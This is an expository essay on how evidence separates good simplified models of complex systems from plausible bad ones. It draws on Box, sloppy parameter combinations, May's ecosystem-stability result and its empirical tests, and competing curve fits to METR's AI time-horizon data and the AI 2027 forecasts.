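# Simplified mathematical models of complex systems, and how evidence separates the good ones from the plausible bad ones

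## What a lossy model is, and the claim to be examined

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that represents some part of the world, called its target system, so that people can work out what that system will do. Weather forecasters model the atmosphere, and epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. A bus timetable is also a model, even if the bus company doesn't call it one.

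A lossy model discards information about its target system, so nobody can reconstruct the system from the model. A bus timetable, for example, is the same for a wet Monday with roadworks and a dry Tuesday in the school holidays, so someone who has only the timetable cannot tell which day it was. Most of this loss is deliberate. A passenger wants to know when to leave the house, and a full record of every engine, traffic light and fellow passenger would take too long to read.

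### The parts of a model

The statistician George Box, in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), wrote a model in this general form:

y = f(x, θ) + e

Here y is the quantity to predict, x stands for the inputs, θ for the parameters and e for the error, which is the gap between what the function f gives and what happens. For a simple timetable the formula might be

arrival time = departure time + b × number of the stop

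The departure time and the number of the stop are inputs, which change from case to case. The number of minutes the bus needs per stop, b, is a parameter, which the modeller sets, usually from data, and then keeps fixed. Box treated the error as the joint effect of all the inputs that the model omits, usually because nobody knows them. For the bus, these would include rain, roadworks and passengers who pay in small coins.

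Suppose an inspector times the 8 o'clock bus to the tenth stop for one working week and gets 31, 29, 30, 32 and 28 minutes. The average is 30, so she sets b at 3 minutes, and her timetable misses the five observed times by 1.2 minutes on average. That figure measures fit, the agreement between a model and the data used to build or tune it. A colleague proposes a rule with five parameters, one for each weekday (31 minutes on Mondays, 29 on Tuesdays and so on). His rule fits perfectly. The next week the bus takes 29, 31, 30, 28 and 32 minutes. The inspector's timetable is again off by 1.2 minutes on average, and the colleague's rule is off by 2.4.

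In the second week both rules made out-of-sample predictions, meaning predictions about data that had not been used to build, tune or choose the model. If the company had tried twenty rules and kept whichever did best in the second week, that week's data would have been used to choose the model, and only a third week could have tested it. The inspector's advantage also illustrates one of Box's reasons for preferring models with few parameters, which is that they typically give more precise results.

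Her rule still has a fault that she cannot fix by taking more timings and adjusting only b. A bus that falls behind finds more people at the next stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind. If each stop adds a fifth to the delay, a bus that is one minute late at the first stop is more than five minutes late at the tenth. The formula has no term for delay, so no value of b can reproduce this. A larger b improves the predictions for late days but worsens them for punctual ones. This is structural error, a mistake in the form of a model's equations rather than in its parameter values or starting state. Those other mistakes are easier to fix. A timetable with b at 4 where 3 would be right has a wrong parameter, and one that has the bus leaving the depot at 7:55 has a wrong starting state.

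Because lateness and crowding affect each other, a bus network is also a modest example of a complex system, meaning one with many parts that act on each other, so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts taken singly. The bus behind a late one, for instance, finds fewer people waiting, speeds up and eventually catches it. Such systems are usually nonlinear, which American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* explains as the lack of a simple relationship between changes in the inputs and changes in the outputs. Nonlinear equations can very rarely be solved on paper, so modellers turn to computers. Even then, a perfect replica of the system at every scale and every moment remains an ideal. The modeller of a complex system therefore has no lossless option and must decide what to leave out.

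### Leaving a factor out and describing it falsely

The timetable leaves out the weather. It also gives the bus exactly three minutes between every pair of stops, which the company knows is false. Philosophers of science often call the omission abstraction and the known falsehood idealisation. An abstract description can still be true. For example, "the bus reached the tenth stop at 8:30" can be true even though it omits the driver's name. An idealised description contains a false statement about the target system that has to be withdrawn, because no added detail will make it true.

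Box's own example of a useful wrong model, the ideal gas law, illustrates both omissions and false assumptions. The law, PV = RT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and Box also valued it because its structure comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. The law omits the colour and smell of the gas, which does not make it less accurate. But the usual picture behind it also assumes, falsely, that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. These assumptions cause little error while the molecules are far apart, but the error becomes significant when the gas is compressed far enough.

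Leaving something out of a model often leads to a false assumption. An analyst who leaves out the weather still has to assume something about the errors it causes, and often assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. But wet days come in runs, so an analyst who treats five late buses in one wet week as five separate pieces of evidence against the timetable has counted a single cause five times. Box cited a published analysis in which ignoring this kind of correlation inflated the t values, which measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, by an order of magnitude.

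### What Box's remark does and does not settle

Outside statistics, people know Box mainly for the remark that all models are wrong. *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post by the statistical software company SAS, traces the short form to his 1976 article "Science and Statistics". Box argued there that, since all models are wrong, a scientist cannot reach a correct one by "excessive elaboration" and should look for an economical description instead. The longer form, which adds that some models are useful, dates from a conference in April 1978 and is a section heading in the paper Box published the following year.

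A footnote in that paper explains why a model can always be elaborated further. A modeller assumes that errors follow a bell curve. A critic objects that large errors may be more common than the curve allows, so the modeller adds a parameter. The critic can then object that the errors might be lopsided, or that each might depend on the one before, or on the one before that. Next the critic can question the function f, and then the choice of inputs. The bus company would have the same problem if it added corrections for rain, school holidays and football matches.

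Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful is sound advice against perfectionism. It cannot help anyone choose between models, because it applies to all of them. A timetable that is off by a minute and a timetable for a different city are both wrong. Box did not explain how to recognise the useful ones.

Some statisticians reject the first half of Box's remark. In the magazine Amstat News in February 2015, Mark van der Laan called the statement that all models are wrong "complete nonsense" and objected to giving up estimation based on a true statistical model. A letter in reply, Amstat News' *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’* (2015), argued that for some problems all models are wrong, but that parametric models (those with a fixed formula and a limited set of parameters) are still useful. Whether a model is wrong depends a good deal on how much it asserts.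 "The bus will come at some time today" is a model of a sort, and it is usually true, but nobody can plan a journey by it. Box's remark applies most strongly to models specific enough to plan by.

In 1979 Box asked how a modeller can know what to include and what to omit, and he answered with a procedure. The investigator picks a tentative model based on a first look at the data and what people already know about the subject, then analyses the data as if the model were true. Next, the investigator criticises the model by examining the residuals, the differences between the model's values and the observed ones. A pattern in the residuals suggests a change to the model, and the cycle starts again. If the inspector's residuals are large on wet days, she should try rain as an input. If they grow from stop to stop on bad days, her equation may have the wrong form.

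Box thought the dangerous model is a wrong one that seriously misleads and that the usual checks are unlikely to expose. One reason checks can fail is that a standard fitting method picks the parameter values that make the residuals look as much as possible like patternless noise, whether the model is right or wrong. He wanted statisticians to use knowledge of the field to build in protection against such errors beforehand. This requires them to worry about the right things, a talent he said they had not always shown. Box reckoned the damage from a false assumption as roughly the product of how far it departs from the truth and how sharply the result responds to that departure, so the size of the departure alone is a poor guide to what deserves worry. A slightly false assumption can ruin a result that a grossly false one would barely affect. Similarly, a model's output may depend strongly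 on some combinations of its parameters (stiff combinations) and hardly at all on others (sloppy ones).

### The claim

Box left open how common the useful models are. An anonymous comment made a much bolder claim in August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It appeared under Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a post of 17 August about the field of that name, which studies agents in general through mathematics and philosophy, mostly without experiments. The commenter, by their own description an outsider to AI safety, was repeating something they had written before. They claimed that for every mathematical model of a complex system that is "powerfully predictive, but lossy and reductive", there are a million "similar-looking mathematical models" that miss the essence of the problem and generalise badly. They added that researchers can find out which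 kind of model they have only by engaging with "real-world empirics".

Researchers in agent foundations try to prove theorems about powerful AI agents. Altair said one reason for not experimenting on such agents is that they do not exist. If the commenter is right, such a theorem could be mathematically correct and still describe no AI system that anyone will ever build, and the researchers would have no way to tell.

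"A million" is a figure of speech. The commenter presented it as an extension of a well-known saying by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, about wrong answers outnumbering right ones. A LessWrong page that Ruby (2020) edited contains a similar phrase, "a million ways to get it wrong", though the commenter may have had another passage in mind. Nobody has counted the models, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Changing b from 3 to 3.01 strictly produces a new timetable, which serves every passenger as well as the old one, so counted this way there are infinitely many good models too. The claim makes sense only if it excludes such trivial variants and means that, among models that differ in ways that affect their predictions, the failures greatly outnumber the successes.

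The claim has three parts, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Good models are rare among their look-alikes. A look-alike is a model built in the same style and from similar materials, which an informed reader could mistake for a good one. The colleague's five-parameter timetable is an example, and in the week he built it, it looked like the better of the two. Whether such cases are common presumably depends on the system being modeled, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for gases, epidemics and minds.

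Elegance and rigour do not distinguish good models from bad ones. The inspector's timetable can be used to prove that a passenger who changes at the tenth stop for the 8:35 always has five minutes to spare. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the timetable is right. On the morning when the bus starts a minute late and its delay grows by a fifth at every stop, the passenger misses the connection. The commenter argued that elegance looks like a better guide than it is, because people hear about the beautiful mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and seldom about the rest. This argument is about what people remember, so elegance could still be a weak guide that is better than none.

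The commenter's claim that only evidence can pick out the good models means both that data can separate good models from bad and that nothing else can. Box's procedure relies on the first part, though his warning that checks can miss errors qualifies it. If good models really are rare, the evidence also has to meet a higher standard. Suppose one candidate in a hundred million is good, and a bad candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test by luck. Even with a test this strict, about a hundred bad models will pass along with the good one.

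## Which details a model can leave out

Box judged how much harm a false assumption does partly by how sensitive the result is to it. There is a standard way to measure sensitivity to one kind of detail, the values of a model's parameters. This method also helps explain why models that leave out nearly everything about a system sometimes predict it well.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Suppose the bus inspector splits her three minutes per stop into a driving time d and a loading time l:

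arrival time = departure time + (d + l) × number of the stop

Two minutes of driving and one of loading give the same arrival times as one and a half minutes of each. Someone who times arrivals can therefore learn only the sum of the driving time d and the loading time l, however many buses they time. A timetable for passengers can leave out the split, but a manager considering faster ticket machines needs to know l.

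Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, review a general method for finding such combinations. The modeller lists the outputs that someone could measure and works out how much each one changes when each parameter changes slightly. These sensitivities form a table, J, with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. From J the modeller computes the Fisher information matrix, which records how easily an observer could tell two nearby sets of parameter values apart by the model's outputs alone. When the measurement errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, which is the usual setting for least-squares fitting, the formula is short:

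g = JᵀJ

Each entry of g is the product of two parameters' sensitivities, or the square of one parameter's, summed over all the measurements. An extra minute of either driving or loading per stop delays the bus by n minutes at the nth stop, so the nth row of J is (n, n). Over ten stops, all four entries of g equal 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385.

Each eigenvector of g is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the outputs respond when that combination changes. Lengthening d and l together has an eigenvalue of 770. Lengthening one and shortening the other by the same amount has an eigenvalue of zero, because it doesn't change any arrival time. A simplified model has to keep the combinations with large eigenvalues, which are called stiff, but it can drop those with small eigenvalues, which are called sloppy.

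Most sloppy combinations have a small but nonzero effect. Transtrum and colleagues report that in models from many fields the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each combination matters less than the one before it by about the same factor. Since no gap separates the important combinations from the rest, the modeller still has to decide how much error to accept.

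### Two substances that decay

Their standard example is a sum of decaying exponentials. Imagine a sample that holds one unit each of two radioactive substances, and an instrument that measures only the total amount left:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are the two decay rates. One sample has rates 1 and 2, and in another both rates are 1.5. At time t = 0.1 the totals are 1.724 and 1.721, a difference of about 0.1%. At t = 3 they are 0.052 and 0.022, so the first sample has about 2.4 times as much left as the second. By then the slower-decaying substance makes up nearly all of the first sample's total.

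If the rates are 1.5 − δ and 1.5 + δ, the sum equals 2e^(−1.5t) × cosh(δt). The gap between the rates affects only the cosh factor, which stays close to 1 while δt is small. With δ = 0.5, it grows from 1.001 at t = 0.1 to 2.35 at t = 3.

The eigenvalues follow the same pattern. If we measure the first sample at t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, the larger eigenvalue is about 2,200 times the smaller, and the stiff combination is roughly the sum of the two rates. If we change only the measurement times, to t = 1 and t = 3, the ratio falls to about 100, and the stiff combination consists mostly of the slower rate.

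A model with a single decay rate is therefore fine for the first tenth of a time unit and useless to the owner of a waste store. It would also pass every check that used only early data. Transtrum and colleagues state the condition for safety: a model's predictions are well constrained, even when many of its parameters are poorly known, as long as they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. (The same insensitivity allows rival models to fit one set of data equally well.)

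In another of the paper's examples, time has the opposite effect. Two kinds of particle hop at random, one with hops drawn from a triangular area and the other from a square one. After a single hop, the two clouds of particles have plainly different shapes. After many hops, nobody can tell them apart, provided that the average hop and the spread of the hops are the same, because the sum of many random steps tends towards a bell curve whatever the individual steps look like. Those two details of the hop are therefore enough to predict the late behaviour. Ordinary liquids are similar. Their molecules differ enormously, but over distances and times that are long by molecular standards, their behaviour depends only on density and viscosity.

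### Seventeen models from biology

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined seventeen published models of processes such as the daily rhythms of fruit flies, the division of yeast cells and human metabolism. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. Starting from each model's published parameter values, the researchers calculated how much changing the parameters would change the predicted concentrations of molecules.

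All seventeen models were sloppy. In sixteen of them, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the outputs of those sixteen were over a thousand times as sensitive to the stiffest combination of parameters as to the sloppiest.

One of the seventeen models, for example, describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points. Every parameter remained almost unknown, with a 95% confidence interval spanning more than a factor of 50. The model still made tight predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

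Transtrum and colleagues describe how a stepwise procedure cut this model from 48 parameters to 12, and from 29 differential equations to six, while it still fitted the same data and made the same predictions. Each step finds the sloppiest combination and pushes it to an extreme, where it drops out. One reaction in the model, for example, runs at the rate

k[A][B] / (K + [A])

where [A] and [B] are concentrations and k and K are parameters. If K is much larger than [A], the rate is very nearly (k/K)[A][B]. Only the ratio k/K matters then, and one parameter can replace two. One of the final 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones.

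Eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters, so a modeller who switches a rate from hertz to kilohertz changes them without changing any prediction. Gutenkunst and his co-workers avoided this problem by using relative changes in the parameters. They also found that a typical combination mixes many parameters, so a sloppy combination seldom corresponds to a single part of the model that a modeller could delete. For the same reason, a modeller who measures the parameters one at a time has to measure all of them very precisely, because a single poorly known value often makes the predictions unreliable.

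Sloppiness is common but not inevitable. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, found it in a sum of 48 exponentials but not in the routine task of fitting a plane to data, where the eigenvalues are all roughly the same size.

These findings suggest that good models need not be rare. If only a few parameter combinations matter, any model that gets those about right will predict well, and many such models will be false in their details. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of a model that treats heat as hopping particles. It is wrong about what heat is but still yields the correct equation for how heat spreads. They also suggest that sloppiness is why people can understand the world at all. They point out that macroeconomics would be hopeless if national output depended critically on what everybody had for breakfast.

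That last suggestion is speculative, and the main doubt, which they raise themselves, is that scientists may choose subjects in which they can see simple patterns. The seventeen models don't rule this out, because most of them came from a database of models that biologists had managed to build and publish.

The Fisher information matrix also covers only the parameters in the model. The inspector's matrix has no row for the weather, so she cannot use it to tell whether rain matters. The same applies to anything a modeller fixes by assumption at the start, and ecologists argued for decades over one such assumption.

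### May's random ecosystem

Until the 1970s most ecologists thought that complexity made ecosystems stable. Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces this belief back to at least 1880. One argument was that energy has many routes through a complicated food web, so losing one does little harm. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist by training, published a short mathematical argument for the opposite conclusion.

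May asked whether a community whose populations are in balance is stable, meaning that every population returns to its old level after a small disturbance. The answer depends on the community matrix, a table of numbers that gives the effect of a change in each species' population on the growth of every other species. Nobody had measured these numbers for a large ecosystem, so May drew them at random.

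His model has three parameters. S is the number of species. C, the connectance, is the probability that one species affects another. σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths, which average zero, so helpful and harmful effects balance. Each species also regulates itself, so on its own it would return to its old level after a disturbance, at a rate that May set to 1.

The eigenvalues of the community matrix determine what happens next. If all of them have negative real parts, the disturbance dies away, and if any has a positive real part, it grows. Self-regulation by itself puts every eigenvalue at −1. The random interactions then scatter them over a disc around that point, and when S is large the radius of the disc is very nearly σ√(SC). All the eigenvalues stay on the negative side only if the radius is smaller than the distance from −1 to zero, so the community is almost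 certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. The square root appears because each species feels the effects of about SC others, and effects with random signs partly cancel.

With σ = 0.25 and C = 0.1, a community of 100 species has a value of 0.79 and is stable, while one of 200 species has a value of 1.12 and is unstable. The limit is 160 species. A larger community could be stable only if its species interacted more weakly or with fewer partners.

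The mathematics is sound, and the model has only three adjustable quantities, which makes it about as simple as Box could have wanted. But rain forests and coral reefs persist even though they are large and complex.

### The test on real food webs

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, repeated May's analysis with numbers based on data instead of random ones. They collected 116 food webs from the sea, fresh water and land, each with 6 to 54 species or groups of species. The webs came from Ecopath, a framework that fisheries managers use to balance the flows of food through an ecosystem, and included estimates of how much of each species there was, how fast it grew and what it ate. From these estimates they calculated a community matrix for each web, and measured stability by the real part of the matrix's leading eigenvalue.

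Stability was unrelated to the number of species (P = 0.97) and to connectance (P = 0.98). The spread of interaction strengths explained 2% of the variation in stability, which was not statistically significant. May's combined measure, σ√(SC), explained only 4%, but the relationship was detectable (P = 0.02), so the "no" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. In an earlier study, *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles*, Neutel and Thorne (2014) found no relationship between complexity and stability in two Antarctic ecosystems and 21 other food webs.

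Jacquet and her co-workers then asked what the real webs had that May's did not. They identified four features:

- Strong interactions are concentrated near the bottom of the web.
- Who eats whom follows a pattern.
- The effect of a predator on its prey is correlated with the effect of the prey on the predator.
- Most interactions are weak and a few are very strong.

They removed these features by shuffling or redrawing the numbers in each matrix, a thousand times per web, while keeping S, C and σ the same. Every version of the test removed the first feature, and most also removed others. If May was right about random communities, his relationship should return as the features disappear.

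| Feature removed, besides the first | Slope of instability against σ√(SC) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None removed at all (real webs) | 0.005 | 4% |
| No other | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Who eats whom | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Predator–prey correlation | 0.06 | 20% |
| Many weak interactions | 0.24 | 65% |
| All of them | 0.33 | 66% |

The relationship did return, and removing just one feature, the large number of weak interactions, restored most of it. The experiment supports May's mathematics and shows that his assumption about the interactions does not hold in the real world.

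The correlation between predator and prey should matter because their effects on each other have opposite signs, and so tend to correct a disturbance. If there are too many rabbits, the foxes do well, and the extra foxes eat the extra rabbits. In May's matrix the two effects are separate random draws, so half of the pairs that affect each other in both directions either help each other or harm each other, which can make a disturbance worse.

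Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, had already calculated how much this changes the limit. With a correlation of ρ between the two effects in each pair, the condition for stability becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1. For predators and prey, ρ is negative, and a value of −0.5 would raise the limit in the earlier example from 160 species to 640.

Allesina and Tang calculated that having many weak interactions makes a predator–prey network less likely to be stable, but in the real webs they were the strongest stabilising feature. Jacquet and colleagues think the effect was probably so strong because the webs were small. In a community of several hundred species, the exact distribution of interaction strengths should hardly matter, but in one with 54 species or fewer, a group of two to five species can largely determine its stability. If so, a model of a large enough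 ecosystem might be able to leave this feature out.

The researchers calculated the stability of the 116 ecosystems from food-web models and did not observe any of them recovering from a disturbance. The models assume that each ecosystem is in balance, and the stability values apply only to small disturbances. The researchers also had no data on how strongly each species regulates itself, so they left self-regulation out of the main analysis. When they added it in proportion to each species' biomass, the webs became more stable, but there was still no relationship between complexity and stability. They could not rule out that more complex webs have stronger self-regulation in nature.

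### Whether the model was useful anyway

Many ecologists regard May's model as a success. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), his paper was something of a polemic, a counterexample to the view that complexity is enough to explain stability. He concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies" that keep real ecosystems stable, not that those ecosystems are unstable. Stefano Allesina made the same point in UChicago Medicine's *A classic model for ecological stability revised, 40 years later*: if the mathematics makes complex ecosystems all but impossible and they exist anyway, they must have some feature that the model leaves out.

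This is a good defence, partly because May's explicit assumptions made his model easier to learn from than a vaguer one. When his prediction failed, ecologists had a short list of possible reasons to check, and the shuffling tests covered that list almost item by item. The criterion also implies that species in large, well-connected communities should interact more weakly, and Jacquet and her colleagues found this pattern in their data, with a correlation of −0.64 between σ and √(SC).

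But this defence applies to the model only as a guide to research. Anyone who had used it in 1972 to predict which ecosystems were about to collapse would have done badly. Researchers also needed measurements of real food webs to find out which of the theorem's assumptions had made its prediction fail.

More recent work has found other assumptions that the result depends on. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in disordered dynamical systems*, kept the random interactions but changed how their strength depends on population density. If a species' effect on itself grows faster with density than its effects on others, complexity destabilises the system, as in May's model. If its effects on others grow faster, complexity stabilises the system. A detail missing from May's linear analysis can therefore reverse his conclusion. May also treated all members of a species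 as identical. *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* (2026) instead splits each species into life stages, such as young and adult, which can allow larger communities to be stable.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, uses no random matrices. He splits each predator–prey interaction into the exchange between the two species and the imbalance, which is the difference in size between the predator's gain and the prey's loss. By the simplest measure of a disturbance, the exchange does not add to the disturbance's growth, however strong the exchange is. Only the imbalances can destabilise the community, and only if they exceed the weakest self-regulation in it. Real predators convert only part of what they eat into growth, so the imbalances are often large, but Thorne shows that a measure that weights species differently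 can sometimes offset them. The paper contains no data, but it is valuable because it changes the question from whether large systems are unstable to which structures keep them stable as they grow.

The most recent large set of food webs gives May some support. In *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025) analysed 217 marine webs from the same Ecopath framework. After they accounted for other features of the webs, those with more groups of species were less stable against small disturbances. Jacquet and her co-workers had looked at the number of species by itself and found no relationship with stability.

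Feng's team also simulated larger disturbances, in which random deaths reduced the populations, and recorded how far each web changed and how much it had recovered a year later. Webs with more groups tended to have sparser connections, and sparser webs changed less and recovered better. These are statistical associations across modelled food webs, so they cannot show that adding species to a real sea would have either effect. They do suggest that "stable" was too coarse a word, and that the answer depends on which kind of stability someone wants to predict.

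For some ecosystems, a model may even be able to treat interactions between species as random. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) notes that food webs are highly structured, but argues that for microbes the random assumption is a reasonable first approximation. The paper seeks to explain why stable microbial communities in the laboratory often contain many pairs in which one species would drive out the other if no other species were present. Such communities were common in simulations with random interactions. Using a version of May's limit corrected for communities of moderate size, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi calculated that as many as 60% of the pairs in a ten-species community could be incompatible in this way.

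The laboratory communities fell within the calculated range. This is a fairly lenient test, since the range runs from a single incompatible pair up to the maximum.

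## Why rival models fit the same data

The microbe model passed a test that many other models could have passed. More precise data do not always solve this problem, because rival models can give nearly the same results for everything observed so far and still make different predictions about what comes next.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

Suppose one duckweed plant lands on a pond, and the number of plants doubles every week. After t weeks there are 2^t plants. This exponential model leaves out the size of the pond. A logistic model includes it as a ceiling, K, and gives an S-shaped curve:

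N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

While the plants cover only a small part of the pond, their number almost doubles each week. As it approaches the maximum the pond can support, growth slows to zero.

| Weeks | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 7,660 | about 970 |

An observer who miscounts the plants by one after five weeks cannot tell which pond it is. Counting more carefully hardly helps, because detecting the ceiling of 10,000 in week five requires accuracy to 0.3%, or a tenth of a plant.

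A logistic curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction nearly equal to N/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. An observer whose counts are accurate to 10% will therefore notice the ceiling only when the pond is about a tenth full. In the larger pond this happens just after week ten, and five weeks later the exponential forecast is more than four times too high. (K is a sloppy parameter as long as all the data are early.)

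### How long a task can an AI system complete?

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original study, stresses that it is not how long the system can work on its own. The author also thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

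METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The estimated growth rate of horizons depends on where the trend line starts. They doubled every 196 days in the data since 2019, every 131 days in the data since 2023 and every 89 days in the data since 2024. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take almost exactly five more doublings. That is about 440 days at the fastest of these rates and about 980 at the slowest, so the same measurements support two dates a year and a half apart.

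The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This change alone moves the projected date for tasks that take a working month about 100 days earlier. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

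People who accept the faster recent trend also disagree about what caused it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Someone who thinks the faster pace is permanent can cite the same data.

So far, later measurements favour the faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable that estimate is.

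METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines that question. For each AI system, METR assumes that the chance of success, p, falls with the length of the task, t, along this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, like the duckweed's, but it describes success rates and does not imply a ceiling on progress. Until March 2026 the calculation also penalized steep slopes, which METR now calls a mistake. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

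An AI system can get a longer horizon by doing worse at easy tasks, because those failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line further out. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the same results. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Changes to the data had larger effects:

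| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Allowing for errors in the lengths of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The figures that allow for errors are rough. METR obtained them by adding more errors to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. In simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

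The errors matter because METR often has to guess how long a task takes. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. No task in the current set is longer than 30 hours, so METR has none long enough to test the forecast about the working month, which concerns tasks more than five times that long.

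METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such wide intervals show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later system was obviously more capable.

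Another LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four curves for the growth of AI ability. One was exponential, two grew faster, and one levelled off. All four fit the recorded successes and failures with the same average squared error in their predicted probabilities, 0.067. But the curve that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three always did eventually.

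Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, objected that the post used only recent AI systems. He expected the older data, which go back to 2019, to rule out some of the curves. The post's author refitted all four curves with the older data, and they still fitted about equally well. The older data also had a visible kink, which none of the four smooth curves could match easily.

The author also estimated how well each curve would predict a result left out of the fitting, and again found little difference. This is an out-of-sample test, but the omitted result comes from the same years as the rest, so the test cannot measure how well a curve predicts later years. The four curves differ in their predictions for those later years.

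### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published a forecast alongside it of when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the forecast extended METR's trend for the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

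Two months later titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this curve implies. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, started from the forecasters' central values, a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The next doublings take 4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite, 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon doubles infinitely often in under four years. With t in months, the equation is

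H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Early on, this curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential that doubles every 4.5 months:

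| Months | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Both columns leave out the extra speed-up that the forecasters assumed would come from AI systems helping with AI research. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten months after the forecast, and METR's standard method gives it an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. That is close to both curves, and the choice of fitting method can change the estimate by a factor of two.

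titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the eleven data points that METR had at the time. Each had three parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that could all claim to match the data, if their supporters were allowed to explain away some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

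A second version of the AI 2027 forecast also had the duckweed problem. It fitted a logistic curve to AI systems' scores on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The data could not determine the ceiling, so AI 2027 assumed it was 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best human, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. Blogger titotal pointed out that all these ceilings are above the human score that AI systems had to reach, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 they would never have reached it. When titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, the fitted curve showed scores already near their maximum, which titotal did not believe either.

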